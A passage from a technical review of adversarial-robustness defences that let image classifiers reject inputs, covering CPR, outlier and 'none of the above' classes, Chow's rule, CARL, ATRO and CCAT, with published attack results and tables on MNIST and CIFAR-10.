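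| Nearest rejected version | Rejection free | Step, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp, t = 1 | Ramp, t = 2 | Rejection an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the budget | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| a tenth of the budget | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two older scores are the same in both cases, although a model that rejects after a tenth of the budget is much easier to disable.

No single loss suits every application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, the robust error s(α) is the share of images for which the attacker can either force a rejection within αε or get a wrong label within ε. At α = 0, only rejections of clean images count as errors, which gives Tramèr's robust risk. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts, which gives ordinary robust error. Any suitable loss can then be calculated from the curve. The step loss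 gives s(α₀), and the ramp loss gives

t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα,

which for t = 1 is the area under the curve.

The discount for large perturbations reflects what a classifier can reasonably achieve, not the harm to the user. A driver who has to take the wheel is interrupted whether the sticker on the sign is large or small. When the interruption itself is the harm, the relevant value is the one at α = 1.

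### Rejecting images near the boundary

Chen and colleagues propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which adds a test to an ordinary classifier and leaves the network unchanged. The test is meant to reject any input within a distance δε of the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes.

For two classes, they prove how much this can help. To get the system to accept a wrong label, the attacker must carry the image across the boundary and a further δε beyond it. This is possible only if the boundary lies within (1 − δ)ε of the clean image. To force a rejection within αε, the attacker only has to come within δε of the boundary, which is possible only if the boundary lies within (α + δ)ε. The robust error at α is therefore no higher than the original classifier's ordinary robust error at the budget

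ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

Suppose the classifier labels every clean image correctly and every image is at least ¾ε from the boundary. With δ = ¼, the robust error is zero for every α up to ½. Without rejection, the classifier fails on every image between ¾ε and ε from the boundary. When α exceeds 1 − δ, however, ε′ is larger than ε and rejection may make matters worse. (Setting α = 0 and δ = ½ gives one direction of Tramèr's equivalence between rejection and classification at half the budget.)

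Finding the exact distance to a network's boundary is impractical, so CPR uses a short attack of its own:

1. Record the network's label for the input.
2. Run a few steps of PGD from the input, within a small "consistency radius", to make that label less likely.
3. Reject the input if the label at the end point differs, and otherwise return the recorded label.

On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, and PGD took ten steps. Each prediction therefore needs ten forward and backward passes through the network, plus two more forward passes.

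Measuring the curve takes two attacks. The outer attack searches for a wrong label that the system accepts, so it raises the probability of a wrong class at both the attacked image and the end point of CPR's own PGD run. The inner attack searches for a rejection within αε. One version lowers the network's highest probability, and another searches for a class that is likely at the attacked image and unlikely at the end point. Chen and colleagues computed gradients as if the PGD run left the image unchanged wherever an attack depended on it, because the run has no usable derivative. They tried every attack with several step sizes and random restarts, and counted an image as broken if any attempt succeeded.

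The choice of attack greatly affected the scores. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CPR's robust accuracy with rejection was 71.1% under AutoAttack and 62.9% under the outer attack designed for CPR. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's was 43.7% under the attack from its original paper and 27.7% under one designed to produce confident wrong labels.

The next table gives total robust losses on CIFAR-10; lower is better. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The last column uses twice the attack budget used in training.

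| Defence | Clean images rejected | 8/255, step, α₀ = 0 | 8/255, step, α₀ = 0.05 | 8/255, ramp, t = 1 | 16/255, step, α₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.912 |
| Network with a rejection output | 2.1% | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
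| Learned correction to confidence | 12.1% | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.6% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.781 |

CPR has the lowest loss in every column. CCAT fails on every image once rejections within a twentieth of the budget count as errors. The network with a rejection output has the same loss in all three columns at 8/255, so the attacker could force almost no rejections, and the network behaved much like an ordinary classifier.

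CPR leaves the network unchanged, so its effect is easy to isolate. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47.6% without rejection. CPR raised this to 56.7% when rejections don't count as errors, a gain of 91 images among the 1,000 tested. The network was no harder to fool, but on those images CPR replaced a possible wrong label with a rejection. When rejections count as errors, robust accuracy with CPR is at most 44.4%, lower than without it.

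The contrast is greater on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, a TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 89.3% on its own and 95.8% with CPR when rejections carried no penalty. But an attacker with the full budget could force a rejection or a wrong label on at least 99.6% of images. Unlike CCAT, CPR hardly ever rejected images with small changes, and its loss was only 0.043 when rejections of changes within a fifth of the budget counted as errors. Whether CPR improves on the TRADES network alone therefore depends almost entirely on how much it matters that an attacker can force rejections with larger changes.

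### The trade-off with clean performance

CPR also rejects some clean images that the network would have labelled correctly. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when robustness comes from enlarging the reject region, wherever that region lies.

The analysis considers two classes, 0 and 1, with prior probabilities p₀ and p₁. A fixed decision boundary divides the inputs into a region R₀, where the classifier outputs 0, and a region R₁, where it outputs 1. For each class, f₀ and f₁ are the densities of the clean inputs, and g₀ and g₁ are the densities of the attacked inputs. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the system mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and mislabels.

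Now enlarge the reject region. Let A₀ be the newly rejected part of R₀, and A₁ the newly rejected part of R₁. The nominal error rises by the clean inputs that used to get a correct answer:

p₀ ∫ f₀ over A₀ + p₁ ∫ f₁ over A₁.

Clean inputs that the classifier would have mislabelled counted as errors before and still do. The adversarial error falls by the attacked inputs that used to get a wrong answer:

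p₀ ∫ g₀ over A₁ + p₁ ∫ g₁ over A₀.

(The published proof swaps A₀ and A₁ in the last expression, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Both quantities are positive if the new region contains inputs of each kind, so one error rises whenever the other falls.

The proof holds the attacked inputs fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the enlarged rejection region. Even then, the worst-case adversarial error can only fall or stay the same, because enlarging the region can only remove inputs on which a wrong answer is accepted.

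The result compares a reject region with a larger one that contains it. A badly placed region can still be worse than another on both errors. For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues derive a condition that the best region must meet: moving any edge slightly must give the same reduction in adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. They illustrate it with two exponential distributions. If the boundary lies where the two clean densities are equal, the nominal error is 0.31 and the adversarial error is 0.40. Rejecting everything within 0.3 of the boundary raises the nominal error to about 0.40 and lowers the adversarial error to about 0.31. The proof also keeps the decision boundary fixed, and Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether adjusting the boundary and the reject region together could give a better trade-off.

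In a test on all ten MNIST digits, raising the confidence threshold increased the nominal error and reduced the adversarial error for all four classifiers. CPR's results on CIFAR-10 fit the same pattern. Adding CPR to the adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy with rejection by 9.1 percentage points and reduced the share of clean images labelled correctly from 84.8% to about 80.5%.

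## One extra class for attacked or meaningless inputs

An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of its classes. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and almost all of them are noise. A network trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits still assigns each one a digit by the argmax rule, so the region it labels 3 consists mostly of images that look nothing like a 3. To make the network output a 3, an attacker only has to get an image into that region.

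Natural data fill only a small part of the input space, so a classifier gets no training in the rest of it. An extra class could cover that untrained space. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, argue for a rejection output that they call NULL. They hypothesise that a network can learn where valid inputs lie, as well as the boundaries between classes, and can then reject inputs outside the valid region. Other papers call the extra output an outlier, background, null or "none of the above" class, but in each case the deployed classifier takes the argmax over K + 1 logits.

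The extra class is meant to catch both meaningless and attacked inputs. Static, or a photograph of a shoe shown to a digit classifier, has no correct label, so rejecting it is the right answer. An attacked picture of a 7 is still a picture of a 7, so rejecting it loses an answer that a better model would have given. Static is also far from every digit, whereas the attacked 7 is within the perturbation budget of a real one. Training on one kind of input may therefore do little to help a network recognise the other, and the designs differ mainly in which examples they use for training.

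### An outlier class trained on attacked images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples cannot follow the distribution a network has learned, because the network would then classify them correctly. A statistical test supported them: it reliably told batches of 50 to 100 attacked digits from clean ones for the main attacks on neural networks. But such a test cannot pick out the attacked image in a mixed batch, so they added an outlier class to the network itself:

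1. Train an ordinary network on the clean images.
2. Attack that network on each training image.
3. Train a second network on the clean images with their usual labels and the attacked images with the label "outlier", in batches that are two-thirds clean and one-third attacked.

They tested the second network against white-box and black-box attackers, mainly with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the whole image in one large step away from the current label. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) alters a few pixels, one at a time, until the network gives a chosen label. The table shows white-box results on MNIST, with colour values from 0 to 1.

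| Outlier class trained on | Attack in the test | Correct label | Rejected | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.01% | 99.93% | 0.06% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 0.02% | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 2.04% | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 0.22% | 98.45% | 1.33% |
| FGSM | JSMA | 0% | 9.63% | 90.37% |

In the first row, the network gives almost no wrong labels, but its near-perfect score comes entirely from rejections, and it recognises only one attacked digit in 10,000. Rejection was probably also more likely because FGSM had no target class. It moves an image away from its label towards any other class, and training had made the outlier class the most likely result. With JSMA, Grosse and colleagues always targeted the highest-scoring real class, and 16% of the attacked digits got a wrong label. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the choice of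 target may not explain the whole difference.

The most damaging result is in the last row, where a class trained on FGSM images detects almost no JSMA images, although a class trained on JSMA images detects FGSM images fairly well. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concludes that the method needs data on an attack beforehand and remains vulnerable to new attacks. It also says that results from small networks with few classes may not carry over to larger networks.

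Accuracy on clean digits fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network rejected about 0.5% of clean images. The benefits were less consistent on other data. For DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used in malware research, the outlier class gave no protection against FGSM. JSMA still succeeded, though it had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues correctly count this as increasing the attacker's work by more than 150%, but the attacker still altered only about six of 955 features.

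In black-box attacks through a substitute network, JSMA images made on an ordinary substitute got a wrong label 2.7% of the time on MNIST. When the attacker copied the defence by giving the substitute its own outlier class, the figure rose to about 6.7%, although the defended network still rejected most of the images.

### A NULL probability that grows with the perturbation

If a network learns to reject every altered image, it may also reject ordinary test images that differ a little from its training data. Hosseini and colleagues therefore tie the NULL probability to the size of the change. They train a network briefly on clean images, then attack validation images one pixel at a time until the predicted label changes, and record the share of pixels each attack altered. This gives a function f(r), the share of validation images whose predicted label the attack can change by altering at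 most a share r of the pixels.

The main stage of training alternates between clean and attacked images. For an attacked image with a share r of its pixels changed, the network learns to produce these probabilities:

- NULL: f(r)
- the true class: q(1 − f(r))
- each of the other classes: (1 − q)(1 − f(r))/(K − 1)

Here q is the probability that the true class should get on a clean image, 0.9 for MNIST. If a perturbation of a given size would have fooled a fifth of the validation images, the target probabilities are 0.2 for NULL and 0.72 for the true class, so the network should still classify the image as its digit. NULL overtakes the true class when f(r) exceeds q/(1 + q), or about 0.47, so the network learns to reject an image only when the change is large enough to have fooled nearly half of the validation images. The rejection loss of Chen and colleagues later put the same intuition into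 a score by penalizing rejection more heavily when the image is only slightly altered.

A search generates the attacked training images by jointly raising the probabilities of all the wrong classes except NULL. The number of altered pixels varies at random, up to the number at which f reaches one. The network therefore trains on small, medium and large perturbations of images from each class.

Hosseini and colleagues designed the defence for black-box systems only. They consider two attackers, both of which work through a substitute model. The weaker one, which they call "blind", has a few labelled images and cannot query the system. The stronger one can also query the system and see the label it returns. They count a NULL answer as a failed attack.

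On MNIST, no adversarial image transferred under either threat model. On GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that changed every pixel slightly. The network usually gave the correct label for small perturbations and NULL for large ones, so the errors came from medium-sized ones. Accuracy on clean images was 99.46% on MNIST and 97.37% on GTSRB, compared with 99.35% and 97.77% for an undefended network.

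The attacker in these tests had only 100 labelled digits for training the substitute, or 150 traffic signs, which is fewer than four of each kind. Even so, blind attacks of this sort worked well without the defence. By changing a tenth of the pixels, the attacker got an undefended MNIST network to give the chosen wrong digit for 66% of transferred images. NULL labelling therefore did stop this attacker, but the experiments did not test it against one who knew the weights.

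### Background and null images

A background class takes its examples from outside the task. For a digit classifier, the designer might use letters, textures or photographs instead of attacked digits, hoping that the network will learn a tighter boundary around each digit. An attacker who wants to turn a 7 into a 3 might then have to cross a region classified as background. Training uses no attacks, so the class cannot overfit to one. But the unrelated images are unlikely to lie within the allowed perturbation of any real digit, so training does not force the network to assign the background class to the region the attacker will search.

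Background classes are a more natural defence against a different kind of attack, which starts from an input outside all the known classes and alters it until the classifier accepts it as one of them. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) studies this attack. Such inputs belong to none of the known classes, so rejection is the only right answer. The paper found that a plain background class was not enough on its own even for this purpose. As a first step, it proposes training classifiers with a background class on attacked versions of these inputs.

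Other defences train networks on a mix of artificial null images made in several ways. On MNIST, the best of these networks classed nearly all adversarial examples as null and kept high accuracy on clean digits. As with the outlier class, the high score on adversarial examples comes from rejecting them.

### The outlier class under a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner included the outlier class in a study of ten detectors from seven papers. They had no access to the original code, so they rebuilt the defence on MNIST and confirmed that it caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. Then they strengthened it by training the outlier class on examples from their own, more powerful attack.

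The first attacker, who did not know about the defence, made adversarial images for the ordinary network and submitted them to the defended one. The defended network rejected 98.5% of them and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% got a wrong label.

The second attacker had the weights of the defended network and ran the same attack on it directly. This raised the success rate from under 1% to 100%, although the defence was the same. The average ℓ2 length of the changes was 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 8%.

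The attack needed no new objective. To reach a wrong label t, it lowers the value of the highest other logit minus z(t), where the other logits now include z(⊥). This objective agrees with the deployed rule as long as the attacker never targets ⊥.

A third attacker knew how the defender had trained the network but could not see its weights. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, trained a defended network on each half, and used images made on one to attack the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as between two undefended networks, with changes only 4% larger. But the changes were more than twice as large as in the white-box test (5.3 against 2.26).

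This result differs sharply from the zero transfer rate for NULL labelling on the same digits. Both the defences and the attackers were different. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had half the training set, built a copy of the defence and deliberately made images that the copy misclassified with high confidence. Hosseini and colleagues tested attackers with 100 digits and weaker gradient attacks. Much of the difference between 0% and 98% probably comes from the attacker, though nobody in either study ran the stronger attack on the NULL-labelled network.

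Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the result in a footnote to their paper, conceding that optimisation-based attacks defeat the outlier class but adding that they need more computation. This is a real obstacle for an attacker with little time, but it did not prevent Carlini and Wagner from attacking every image in the test set.

### Any detector as an extra class

The study's other lasting contribution is the combined function G, which turns a classifier and a separate detector into one network with a rejection output by appending (d + 1) · max z(j) to the list of class logits. An attacker who wants class 2, for example, can then target both the classifier and the detector with one attack.

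| Class logits | d | Outputs of G | Attack objective | What the attack must lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | −0.5 | (4, 2, 0, 2) | 4 − 2 = 2 | class 1 relative to class 2 |
| (2, 4, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 4, 0, 6) | 6 − 4 = 2 | the detector's logit |
| (2, 4, 0) | −0.5 | (2, 4, 0, 2) | 2 − 4 = −2 | nothing, the attack has succeeded |

In the first row, the detector accepts the image but the network still predicts class 1, so the gradient step targets the classifier. In the second, the network predicts class 2 but the detector rejects the image, so the objective is 4d and the gradient step targets the detector. The attacker doesn't have to choose how to weight the classifier and detector, because the objective depends on whichever one is blocking the attack.

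The conversion also works for a confidence threshold, with d = τ − M(x), if the score changes smoothly enough for a gradient to be useful. Conversely, any network with a rejection output contains a detector, with logit z(⊥) − max over k of z(k). Moving the rejection decision between a separate network and an extra class may make training easier or harder, but it does not change what the attacker has to achieve.

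The experiments support this. One of the ten defences was a second network trained to tell attacked digits from clean ones. The attacks on G that got past it made changes averaging 2.31 in length, close to the 2.26 for the outlier class. Carlini and Wagner note that such similar defences should be expected to perform alike.

Another of the ten attaches a detector to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Even after training on examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 81% of that attack's images and accepted only 72% of clean images. In both tests, the attacker was not trying to evade the detector. When the attacker used G, every attack succeeded. The average change to the image grew by about a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but was still invisible to a person. Images made against one copy of the detector also got past another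 copy 84% of the time, or 98% with larger changes.

This construction suits only some of the ten detectors, and Carlini and Wagner wrote separate objectives for the rest. White-box attacks broke all ten. Against five of them, the attacker needed no more distortion than against an undefended network, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The largest increase in distortion for any detector was 95%.

### Null labels against black-box attackers

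Mahmood and colleagues later tested nine defences against black-box attackers. Only two can return a null label instead of a class. Buffer Zones gives each voting classifier a version of the image altered by its own secret transformation. The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to copies of an image and applies a statistical test to the resulting logits.

Their strongest attacker starts with all the defence's training images and replaces the labels with the defence's own outputs. The attacker trains a substitute on this data, adds a slightly altered copy of each image, queries the defence again, and repeats the cycle. Six standard attacks on the finished substitute then produce the adversarial images. The defence's score is the share of those images on which the attack fails, minus the same share for an undefended network.

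Mahmood and colleagues tested two defences that can return a null label, Buffer Zones and The Odds Are Odd. They counted a null label as a failed attack and did not train the substitute model on rejected images. On CIFAR-10, these were the only defences to improve on the undefended network by more than 25 percentage points. Against the attack that worked best on the undefended network, the eight-classifier version of Buffer Zones gained 66.7 points and The Odds Are Odd gained 31.9.

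Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, since the other seven defences can't reject inputs. The reported gains combine images that the defence labelled correctly with those it refused to label, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from correct labelling. A second explanation, from Mahmood and colleagues, is that each null answer deprives the attacker of a training example, which makes the substitute model a poorer copy.

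That explanation depends partly on their decision to discard those examples. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that a substitute with its own NULL class worked only slightly better than one trained without the rejected images, because most queries came back as NULL and gave the attacker little information about the boundaries between real classes. So the loss of information seems to be real, but it only hinders an attacker who depends on the defence for labels. Carlini and Wagner's black-box attacker already had labelled images and reproduced the whole defence without querying the target. The secret transformations in Buffer Zones would make such a copy harder to build.

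The gains were also uneven. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, The Odds Are Odd averaged only 2.3 points better than no defence across attackers with different amounts of data. On the same dataset, Buffer Zones gained 80.9 points against the strongest attacker, but it reduced clean accuracy by 15.8 points, and by 17.1 points on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated The Odds Are Odd with a white-box attack.

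### Why an attacker can find a way around

The extra class protects an image only if either z(⊥) or the true logit is the highest at every point within the budget. An attack used in training supplies just one of these points, the one where a single search on a single network ended. Another attacker can reach a different point by changing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image in other proportions.

The network generalises from those points. Carlini and Wagner found that an outlier class trained on untargeted attacks also caught targeted ones, and that training on barely misclassified images was enough to catch confident misclassifications. The class therefore learns something about how such perturbations look. But all the adversarial training images came from attacks on the original network. Adding the class moves the decision boundaries, so an attack on the new network ends at a point that those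 images did not cover. The 10% increase in distortion suggests that the attacker didn't have to search much further from the original image.

The extra class may also learn a quirk of the dataset. Carlini and Wagner examined another of the ten detectors, which relied on a statistical difference between clean and attacked digits. They traced the difference to the outermost pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which existing attacks often changed. An attacker could remove the difference by leaving those pixels alone, and on CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference. They did not test whether the outlier class used the same clue, but a network trained to separate clean digits from attacked ones would probably learn it. This alone makes high detection rates on MNIST weak evidence that the defence works.

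A designer could attack the second network, add the new examples to the outlier class, train a third network, and repeat. This is adversarial training with a different label on the attacked images, and it likewise depends on the strength of the attack used to generate them. The designer must also decide how small a change the network should reject, a question Hosseini and colleagues answered with f(r). Certified designs avoid relying on examples by proving a bound that holds at every point within the perturbation budget.

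### Recent "none of the above" classes

The idea has remained in use under another name. In *Reducing Adversarial Failures in Neural Networks*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Mendolia (2023) trains classifiers with a "none of the above" class as a defence against adversarial examples. Patrick McClure, who advised on the thesis, later joined the team that tested such defences.

*Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense* (Jatho, Barton and colleagues, 2026) works out how seven well-known attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fail when the network has a "none of the above" class, then adapts all eight. The adapted attacks show that adding the class does not by itself prevent evasion, as Carlini and Wagner had found for the outlier class nine years earlier.

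Standard attacks can also fail in less obvious ways than drifting towards ⊥ or stopping at a rejection. FAB, which looks for the nearest change of label, may find the border with the rejection region and report a point there as the closest adversarial example. AutoAttack's targeted searches try nine targets, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. A network with an extra output has ten alternatives to the true class, so if ⊥ is one of the nine targets, the attack leaves out a real class.

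All of these faults raise the defence's score when rejections count as safe, and a designer who runs an unmodified attack may not notice them. Jatho and colleagues have released their adapted attacks for use in later evaluations of extra-class defences.

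## Rejection by confidence or by a trained rejector

A system that rejects inputs with low confidence, measured as the highest softmax probability, needs a threshold. Chow's rule, which comes from research on character recognition, sets the threshold by the penalty for a rejection. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites the two main papers on the rule, from 1957 and 1970.

### Chow's rule

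Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct label costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting is cheaper when c is below 1 − p, so the rule is:

reject if p < 1 − c.

At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8. If an image's most likely class has probability 0.75, answering has an expected loss of 0.25 and rejecting has a loss of 0.2, so the system rejects the image. With two classes, the most likely class always has probability of at least one half, so the rule stops rejecting once c reaches one half. With ten classes, it can still reject at any c below 0.9.

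This reasoning fails when an attacker can change p. If the attacker finds a point where a wrong class has probability 0.92, the rule calculates an expected loss of 0.08 for answering, but the actual loss is 1. A higher threshold makes the attacker search for a more confident error, but also rejects more clean images.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a confidence threshold in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. For an undefended 18-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images, this raised accuracy from 95.36% overall to 98.40% on accepted images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was 0.22% without the threshold and 0.18% with it, so the threshold gave no protection. For an adversarially trained network, it raised accuracy under attack slightly, from 53.58% to 57.23%.

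Four methods published between 2019 and 2021 are meant to fix the rule of rejecting low-confidence inputs. They either replace confidence with another quantity or train the network to assign lower confidence to its errors under attack.

### Distance to the boundary, and CARL

Laidlaw and Feizi begin with a baseline that takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects every input within a distance γ* of the decision boundary, instead of rejecting by confidence. Chen and colleagues later built their consistency-based rejection method, CPR, on the same idea.

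The effect of γ* depends on each clean image's signed margin. This is its distance to the boundary if the classifier labels it correctly, and minus that distance if it doesn't. Let F(r) be the share of clean images whose signed margin is below r. Then

natural error = F(γ*), and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ*).

The natural error is the share of clean images that the system mislabels or rejects, meaning those with a signed margin below γ*. The adversarial error is the share of images for which an attacker can get the system to accept a wrong label, which requires bringing the signed margin below −γ*. A change of size ε lowers the margin by at most ε, so only images that start below ε − γ* are at risk. Raising γ* therefore lowers the bound on adversarial error but raises the natural error.

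Like CPR, the baseline has to run an attack on every input it receives. Laidlaw and Feizi wanted to avoid this expense, and to let the width of the reject region vary from place to place. Their second method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains one network with K classes and a rejection output. Its loss for each image is

−log p(y | x) + λ ℓ(x′) + η ‖G‖₁.

The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image x. The second applies to an attacked copy x′ and is low if either the true class or ⊥ has a high probability. CARL sets ℓ to either −log(p(y) + p(⊥)) or the product of −log p(y) and −log p(⊥). The third term keeps the margin from changing abruptly by penalising G, the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. A larger λ makes the network reject more.

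To make x′, Laidlaw and Feizi first tried maximising ℓ directly, but training often failed because of gradient masking. They switched to margin objectives that push a wrong class above both the true class and ⊥. One starts with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner objective and gradually adds the rejection output. A network trained against one objective tended to be weak against attacks using another, so on CIFAR-10 they picked one of two at random during training. Some attacks also used shrinking steps, because a large step could jump over a narrow gap between the correct region and the reject region.

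They tested CARL with six attacks, all aimed at the classifier and the rejection output together. Four used PGD with 100 steps. The other two adapted DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and moves the image to the nearest decision boundary. The table gives percentages of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

| Defence | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Accepted with a wrong label under attack |
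|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection (γ* = 0) | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Baseline, γ* = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Baseline, γ* = 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = ½ | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, product loss, λ = ½ | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

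The low adversarial errors in the last column overstate how well the strictest models perform. With γ* = 8/255, the adversarial error falls from 50.9% to 11.7%, but the system labels only 49.7% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy with rejection can't exceed that. The same classifier without rejection has a robust accuracy of 49.1%. Rejecting nearly half of all clean images therefore raises robust accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

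CARL's advantage over the baseline on CIFAR-10 is small. At λ = ½ with the product loss, it labels 1.5 percentage points more of the clean images correctly than the baseline at 4/255, and attacks cause wrong labels 1.0 point less often. The comparison may be slightly unfair to CARL, which was tested against all six attacks while the baseline was tested only against PGD. CARL's advantage is larger on MNIST, where its adversarial error is less than half the baseline's at the same natural error.

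The six attacks often succeeded on different images. For the sum loss at λ = 1, the best single attack reached 30.1%, but all six together reached 35.8%, so another attack would probably find still more errors.

### ATRO, a rejector with a fixed cost

CARL doesn't penalise rejecting an attacked image, whereas *ATRO* applies a fixed penalty c. ATRO trains two functions, f and r, for binary classification with labels −1 and +1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the system rejects x when r(x) is negative or zero. The loss at the worst input within the attack budget is 1 if the system accepts a wrong label, c if it rejects the input, and 0 if it accepts the correct label. An attacker who can't get a wrong label accepted can therefore still raise the loss to c by forcing a rejection.

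A separate function r can carve out reject regions that a threshold on f cannot. This could help with confident errors, which lie far from the boundary of f. But the loss jumps between its three values, so gradient methods can't minimise it. Kato and colleagues substitute a smoother upper bound:

max( 1 + (α/2)(r(x′) − y f(x′)), c(1 − β r(x′)), 0 ),

where α and β are positive constants. If the system accepts a wrong label, r is positive and y f is not, so the first term is at least 1. If it rejects, the second term is at least c.

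For linear models, Kato and colleagues can compute the worst case exactly. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers a linear score the most by shifting every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For neural networks, they approximate the worst case with PGD. In both cases, the training attack targets the classifier f and the rejector r together. They note that an attacker who targets only the classifier is weaker.

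The ATRO paper trained linear models on a small benchmark called australian with a budget of 0.001 and attacked them with a budget of 0.01. At c = 0.2, ATRO had an error of 13.1% and rejected 15.1% of inputs. Adversarial training without rejection had an error of 23.7%. A rejector trained without attacks had an error of 49.2% and rejected nothing. At an attack budget of 0.1, however, every method had an error of 55.3%, and neither ATRO nor the rejector trained without attacks rejected any inputs, because the attack fooled both the classifier and the rejector.

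The neural-network results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the main task was only to detect whether an image showed an airplane, with c = 0.3. At 8/255, ATRO reduced the error from 32.7% to 16.7%, compared with a network that had a rejector but no adversarial training. The rejection rate fell from 4.1% to 3.8%, so the improvement did not come from more rejections. Adversarial training alone may explain the lower error, since the test included no adversarially trained network without a rejector for comparison. If the test set kept CIFAR-10's usual proportions, a model that always predicted "not an airplane" would have had an error of only 10%. The description of the test attack includes a wrong target class but no term for getting past the rejector.

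### Labels that fade with the perturbation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, keep the plain confidence threshold and change what the network learns. Ordinary adversarial training teaches it to give the true class a high probability everywhere within the budget. They argue that this confidence has no sensible continuation outside the budget, where adversarial examples of other kinds lie. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original:

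1. Split each batch into a clean half and a half to attack.
2. For each image in the second half, search for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Compute λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ, with ρ = 10.
4. Train the network to give the true class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K, and each other class (1 − λ)/K.
5. Train on the clean half with ordinary labels.

The training target for the true class falls very quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, it is 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.101 at half the budget, almost the same as for every other class. On SVHN the rejection threshold was about 0.6. The target falls below that once the perturbation exceeds about 6% of the budget, so the network is trained to have low enough confidence on very slightly altered images that they are rejected. This explains why Chen and colleagues could make CCAT reject nearly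 every image with a tiny change.

Stutz and colleagues also show why fading labels help clean accuracy, using a small example in which two points lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. Adversarial training uses both labels as targets at the same place, so even the best classifier gets the rarer point wrong. CCAT uses a uniform target at distance ε, so the clean label determines the prediction and the error is zero.

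They set the threshold so that the system rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Their attack raises the probability of the strongest wrong class, which both fools the classifier and gets past the threshold. It also undoes any step that doesn't improve the objective. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 among images for which the attacker can reach some accepted point. All three methods could reject inputs, and training used only the attack in the first row. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts the altered pixels.

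| Attack | Adversarial training, half clean | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.06 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, ε = 24 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
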